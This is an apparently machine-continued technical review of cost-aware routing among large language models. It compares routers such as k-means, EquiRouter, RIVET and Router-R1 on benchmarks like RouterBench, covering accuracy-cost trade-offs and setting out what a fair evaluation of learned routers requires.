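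Suppose a small model gets a question wrong at a scaled cost of 0.02, a medium model gets it right at 0.2, and a large model gets it right at 1. The medium and large models tie when λ is 0. The medium model is best when λ is between 0 and about 0.85, and the small model is best above that, even though its answer is wrong. So a cheap wrong answer counts as a routing error only if another choice has a higher U. A router's shortfall is the average U of the best choices minus the average U of the router's choices.

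The oracle always makes the best choice because it is given the answers in advance, so no real router can match it. It also benefits from luck. If nine models guess independently on a yes-or-no question, at least one is right 99.8% of the time. When Lu and colleagues reduced this effect by sampling each model ten times and using the majority result, the oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. Repeated sampling removes the luck of a single sample, but a model that makes the same guess every time can still be right by luck.

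### Picking one model per question

Tsai and Tran tested their prediction network on RouterBench, a public record of 11 models' results on 36,497 questions. The network received the questions in 20 batches and, for each question, only the result of the model it picked. Its reward is gated: quality × e^(−λc), where c is the log-scaled cost. As λ rises, a stronger model has to raise the chance of success by a larger factor to be worth picking.

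The network earned an average reward of about 0.60, compared with about 0.52 for always taking the cheapest model and 0.32 for picking at random. It spent about a third as much as a reference that maximizes quality, but its answers were noticeably worse. It therefore seems to err towards cheap answers. But Tsai and Tran don't report the cost weight they used or results at other weights, so it's unclear whether the network gave up more quality than the weight justified.

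They also leave out the most important baseline, which is to answer every question with the model that has the highest average reward. Their comparison router, RouteLLM, chose between that model and the one with the lowest average reward, and earned about 0.35. Always using the better of the two might have matched the network.

Lu and colleagues' results suggest it would have come close. On RouterBench, the top 15 of their 21 methods differed in accuracy by only 0.23 percentage points. The researchers then applied cost weights to the trained routers. The table shows U multiplied by 100 for five methods. K-means groups similar questions and picks one model per group, and the last three methods train a predictor.

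| Router | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 80.4 | 56.0 | 32.6 | 17.2 | 3.4 |
| K-means | 80.4 | 57.9 | 33.3 | 17.1 | 3.4 |
| Zooter | 80.4 | 57.7 | 32.7 | 14.8 | 3.4 |
| EquiRouter | 80.4 | 57.2 | 32.5 | 14.6 | 3.4 |
| IRT-Router | 77.5 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 13.6 | 3.4 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that no leading method has a substantial advantage when cost is taken into account. This holds on their own benchmark, where the top five methods differ by at most 0.33 points at each weight. On RouterBench at λ = 0.7, however, the two simplest methods lead all the others by more than two points.

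IRT-Router tends to err by choosing cheap models that answer wrongly. Its scores from λ = 0.2 upward lie on a straight line, which implies that its choices stopped changing. Solving that line for accuracy and cost gives about 49% accuracy at about 2% of the highest cost. IRT-Router was therefore already choosing the cheapest models at λ = 0.2, where the better methods still gained from using more expensive ones. By λ = 0.9, the other methods score almost the same as IRT-Router, so they are probably choosing the cheapest models too, which is close to the right choice at that weight.

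When cost was given no weight, the routers picked each model about as often on hard questions as on all questions. Lu and colleagues increased the training set from 23,027 to 302,371 questions, used a larger encoder and fine-tuned it. Together, these changes raised the average accuracy of eight trained routers by only 1.24 points, to 69.4%. A nearest-neighbor router reached the same accuracy with the larger training set and encoder but without fine-tuning.

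### Overspending when the budget is loose

Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, used a budget for each question instead of a cost weight. The router picks the highest-scoring model whose predicted cost fits the budget. As they raised the budget, several routers sent nearly every RouterBench question to GPT-4. The oracle, which takes the cheapest of several equally good models, used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of the questions. *RouterArena* (2025) compared 12 routers and likewise found that they make poor use of cheaper models.

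On 94.7% of RouterBench questions, models at different prices did equally well. Lai and colleagues include questions that every model gets wrong, where the ideal choice is the cheapest model. When a more expensive model was no better than a cheaper one, a router trained to predict quality still ranked the more expensive model higher 97.6% of the time, and a nearest-neighbor router did so 78.8% of the time. When Lai and colleagues removed each model's average score and kept only the part specific to the question, these rates fell to between 46% and 49%, so the preference came from the models' average scores.

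A budget does not reward a router for correcting this, since leaving money unspent adds nothing to the reward. Subtracting a cost penalty from the training target produced the opposite error. On RouterBench, the penalized router's accuracy peaked at 78.5%, about two points below the best routers, and it did not match the strongest single model at any budget on any of four benchmarks.

Lai and colleagues' own router, EquiRouter, ranks models by quality and uses price only to break ties. It matched the strongest single model at 89% of that model's cost on RouterBench and at 78% to 95% on the other three benchmarks. The tie-breaking contributed little, since the RouterBench figure was still 89% without it. The measure also exaggerates small differences, because nearest neighbors counts as never having matched the strongest model on RouterBench even though it fell short by at most 0.05 percentage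 points. The table above shows an earlier version of EquiRouter, which does no better than k-means at any weight.

### Choosing again at every turn

*Response-Informed Value Estimation for Cost-Aware Multi-Turn LLM Routing* (2026) describes RIVET, which picks a model at each turn of a task. RIVET uses reinforcement learning too, but it trains a small network, mostly on recorded attempts. Six models and a router that picked at random each attempted 200 training tasks, for a total of 1,400 recorded attempts. The network learned from these to predict the reward that would follow each choice of model. RIVET then made up to 140 live attempts. The reward is additive.

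The table shows results on 141 test tasks from MINT, a benchmark of reasoning tasks that take up to ten turns. Avengers-Pro assigns models to clusters of similar questions, and MTRouter is an earlier router that also chooses at every turn.

| System | Tasks solved | Cost relative to DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro alone | 119 | 1.00 |
| Nearest neighbors | 121 | 1.37 |
| Avengers-Pro | 121 | 0.13 |
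| MTRouter | 120 | 0.79 |
| RIVET, λ = 0.05 | 124 | 0.20 |
| RIVET, λ = 0.5 | 120 | 0.12 |

Without a cost term, RIVET overspent and was less accurate. Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.5 cut spending by 39% but solved four fewer tasks, and more of the errors were then cheap, wrong answers. The much simpler Avengers-Pro does about as well as RIVET at λ = 0.5. RIVET's best setting solves three more tasks than Avengers-Pro but costs 50% more, and because these results come from one random seed, that lead is weak evidence that RIVET is better.

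RIVET does better on question types outside its training data. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, it got 90.0% right at 9% of DeepSeek V4-Pro's cost, while Avengers-Pro got 87.8% right at 23%. On MuSiQue, where each question requires combining several facts, the live attempts made RIVET cheaper but lowered its accuracy from 55.0% to 51.1%.

### Router-R1 against simple routers

Few studies compare simple routers directly with a language model trained to route. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouter*, gave both kinds the same pool of 18 open models. Averaged over seven test sets, Router-R1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, scored 22.3, while a nearest-neighbors router scored 41.3 and the largest model alone scored 38.7. Router-R1's low score is weak evidence against reinforcement learning, because two other routers that split questions up and combine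 the replies scored 22.4 and 23.2 without it. All three used the same three-billion-parameter model to do the splitting and combining, and that model probably limited their scores.

*RSI-Router* includes a stronger version of Router-R1 that chooses between two models, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its results allow a comparison between the router and a fixed mixture, which sends a set share of tasks, chosen at random, to the large model and the rest to the small one. If the small model has cost c₁ and accuracy a₁, and the large model has cost c₂ and accuracy a₂, a mixture with cost c sends the large model a share s = (c − c₁)/(c₂ − c₁) of tasks and has an expected accuracy of a₁ + s(a₂ − a₁). The last column of the table gives this expected accuracy at Router-R1's cost. Costs are in dollars for the whole test set, and WebShop scores are out of 100.

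| Benchmark | Small model | Large model | Router-R1 | Mixture at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 65.6 / 0.13 | 90.6 / 1.50 | 72.9 / 0.19 | 66.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 14.6 / 0.06 | 34.4 / 1.91 | 20.3 / 0.11 | 15.1 |
| WebShop | 48 / 0.02 | 59 / 0.75 | 49 / 0.23 | 51 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 62.5 / 0.69 | 83.3 / 3.46 | 55.2 / 0.28 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5.3 / 0.17 | 40.0 / 17.10 | 10.7 / 0.31 | 5.6 |

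Router-R1 scores five to six points higher than the mixture on three benchmarks and two points lower on WebShop. So it seems to learn something about when to use the large model, though each test set has only 25 to 64 tasks. Its errors clearly tend to be cheap failures, since it scores far below the large model on every benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, it costs less than half as much as the small model alone and solves fewer tasks. The small model has the lowest price per token, so the router must have used fewer tokens, probably because its attempts ended too soon.

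### What a fair test needs

A fair test would use the same workers and questions for every router, and would train the cost-penalized router at several cost weights, because rankings can change with the weight. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, the most accurate router on general tasks fell to tenth of eleven at the highest cost weight. Each weight also needs several training runs. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports ten random seeds for each learned router, whereas the published results for Router-R1 and xRouter have one run per weight.

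The test should count the cost of the router's own tokens. This makes little difference for a simple router, such as one in *LLMRouterBench* (2026) that has about 460,000 trainable parameters and a running cost that is negligible compared with that of the calls it routes. But a router that is a language model and reasons before every call can use up much of what it saves.

A learned router should be compared with each worker alone, the best worker for each type of task (chosen without using the test answers), and fixed mixtures of workers that cost the same as the router. Router-R1 did worse than a single call to its largest worker at the cost weights that saved the most, and RouteWeaver's 23% saving is relative to the same router without a cost term in its reward. A mixture would show how much of such a saving could come from sending some questions to a cheaper worker at random.

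Finally, the test should report accuracy and spending separately for questions of different difficulty, measured by how many workers answer them correctly:

- If most workers are right, any call to an expensive one is probably overspending.
- If only a few are right, low spending together with low accuracy is a sign of guessing.
- If none are right, the router can only save money or abstain.

Average accuracy can hide how a router does on questions that few models can answer. On Lu and colleagues' benchmark, a nearest-neighbor router got 68% of all questions right but only 34% of those that at most three of the nine models could answer, and the typical trained router did no better on them. These questions make up only 14% of the benchmark, so a cost-trained router that guessed on them would fall below 34% there while its overall accuracy barely changed.

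### What recorded answers cannot score

Defenders of reinforcement learning can object that recorded answers suit only routers that make a single choice, because every model then gets the same question. When a router makes several calls, each reply affects the next query. *TwinRouterBench* (2026) notes that checking every route with n models and m steps takes n^m runs. For Router-R1's six workers and four calls, that is 1,296 runs per question, without counting the different ways the router could word its queries.

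Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how poorly recorded runs predict what happens after a switch between models. She stopped software agents partway through a bug fix, rebuilt the state of their files, and let either the same model or a different one continue. After an early switch to a larger model, only 3% of the recorded later states matched what happened, compared with 27% when the same model continued. For a switch to a smaller model, the figures were 8% and 74%. She also predicted the result of each switch from the new model's own recorded attempt at the task. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the real outcome was a success. The agents solved at most 3% of tasks, so the evidence about success rates is weak, but the mismatch in states doesn't depend on those rates.

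Conversations have the same problem, because a reply can change the user's next question. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) therefore tests routers both on recorded conversations and in live sessions with a simulated user. Later turns can also reveal information missing from the first message. *SWE-Router* (2026) reports that an agent's first few steps show how hard a bug is to fix, which the bug's description often doesn't.

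These are good reasons to test multi-call routers live and to let them choose again after each reply. RIVET's developers tested the effect of choosing again on 59 tasks where RIVET had switched models. When they made it keep its first choice throughout, the number solved fell from 50 to 43, while cost fell by 17.5%. But RIVET is a small network that learned mainly from recorded attempts, so a router can benefit from seeing replies without being a language model trained on thousands of live calls. A language model may still be necessary when the router has to split up a task or write its own queries, which RIVET doesn't do.
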